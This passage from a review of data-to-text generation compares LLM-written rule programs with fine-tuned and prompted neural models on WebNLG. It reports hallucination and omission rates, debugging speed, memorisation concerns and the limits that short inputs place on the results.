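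2. The software architect decides which functions the program needs.
3. The software engineer writes the functions in Python, one at a time.
4. The evaluator runs the program on the tests, and a language model decides whether each output is correct.
5. The code analyst looks at the failures and either sends individual functions back to the engineer or asks the architect for a new design.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the program passes every test, for at most 25 rounds (10 for GPT-4.1). The process needs triples but no reference texts. On WebNLG, it produced one program per category, averaging 168 lines. A typical program groups the triples by subject, turns each group into a clause and joins the clauses into sentences.

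Six experts checked the texts for 100 WebNLG inputs. The rules in this table are those written by GPT-4.1.

| Texts with at least one | BART, fine-tuned | Llama 3.3, prompted | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucination | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| Minor hallucination | 22% | 7% | 0% |
| Omission | 25% | 6% | 6% |
| Disfluency | 20% | 22% | 19% |
| Repetition | 8% | 2% | 2% |

The rules clearly outperformed BART, but BART was a weak baseline. Its hallucination and omission rates are identical to those in Lango and Dušek's earlier study of critics, so they may come from the same annotations. The advantage over Llama is less clear. Llama produced five major hallucinations in 100 texts and the rules produced none, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the two omitted facts equally often.

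Rules can still produce false statements. If a function words a relation incorrectly, every text generated with that function will contain the error, whereas a neural model may make it only occasionally. But a developer can find the function and correct it permanently. Two software engineers, given 25 texts with one word highlighted in each, took an average of 9.6 seconds to find the line of code that had produced the word. They also repaired all the omissions from the human evaluation, almost always within five minutes. The program verbalised the whole WebNLG test set in 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, while Llama took 6,360 seconds on a graphics card.

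The program's main limitation is that it handles only relations from the graph it was built for. Small changes in the data can also cause errors, and some programs crashed on the GEM data because its dates had a different format. An automatic judge rated 73% of the rules' texts about GEM's factual triples as grammatical, compared with 98% of Llama's. Hand-written rules had similar strengths and weaknesses in the GEM task itself. On the DBpedia data, one such system shared first place with Jobanputra and Demberg's for avoiding omissions but came last for grammar and fluency.

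### Familiar data and short inputs

WebNLG has been public since 2017, so current models may have seen its test texts in training. Priyanka and colleagues cannot rule out that their judges or the models they tested had memorised WebNLG. Their three datasets also overlap, so they are not independent checks.

Results on newer data suggest that memorisation is not the main reason for the low error rates. In the GEM task, Jobanputra and Demberg's system received higher ratings on new factual inputs from Wikidata than on those from DBpedia, for omissions (6.19 against 5.79) and for additions (6.15 against 5.61). If the model had relied on memorised texts, its ratings should have been lower on the new inputs, unless these were easier. On the Czech and Slovak data, which Kochelka and colleagues chose partly to avoid memorisation, the large models averaged 4.97 out of 5 in English.

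The short inputs are a more serious limit. Only 45 of the 1,862 graphs in the WebNLG 2017 test set have six or seven triples, and none has more. The Czech and Slovak inputs have up to nine triples. Over that range, the largest OpenAI model in the study kept a score of about 4.95, while the smallest model's score fell from 3.69 for single triples to 3.25 for four or more.

A report on a company or a patient could easily need 50 triples. According to DeepSeek, Gemma-4-31B omitted something from 6.4% of its texts about five triples, or roughly 1.3% per triple. If that rate stayed the same and the omissions were independent, almost half of all texts about 50 triples would be incomplete. The rate might also rise with the number of triples, as it did for T5-large between one and five triples. Priyanka and colleagues expect additions to become more common in longer texts, and their judges missed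 eleven out of twelve additions even in short texts.
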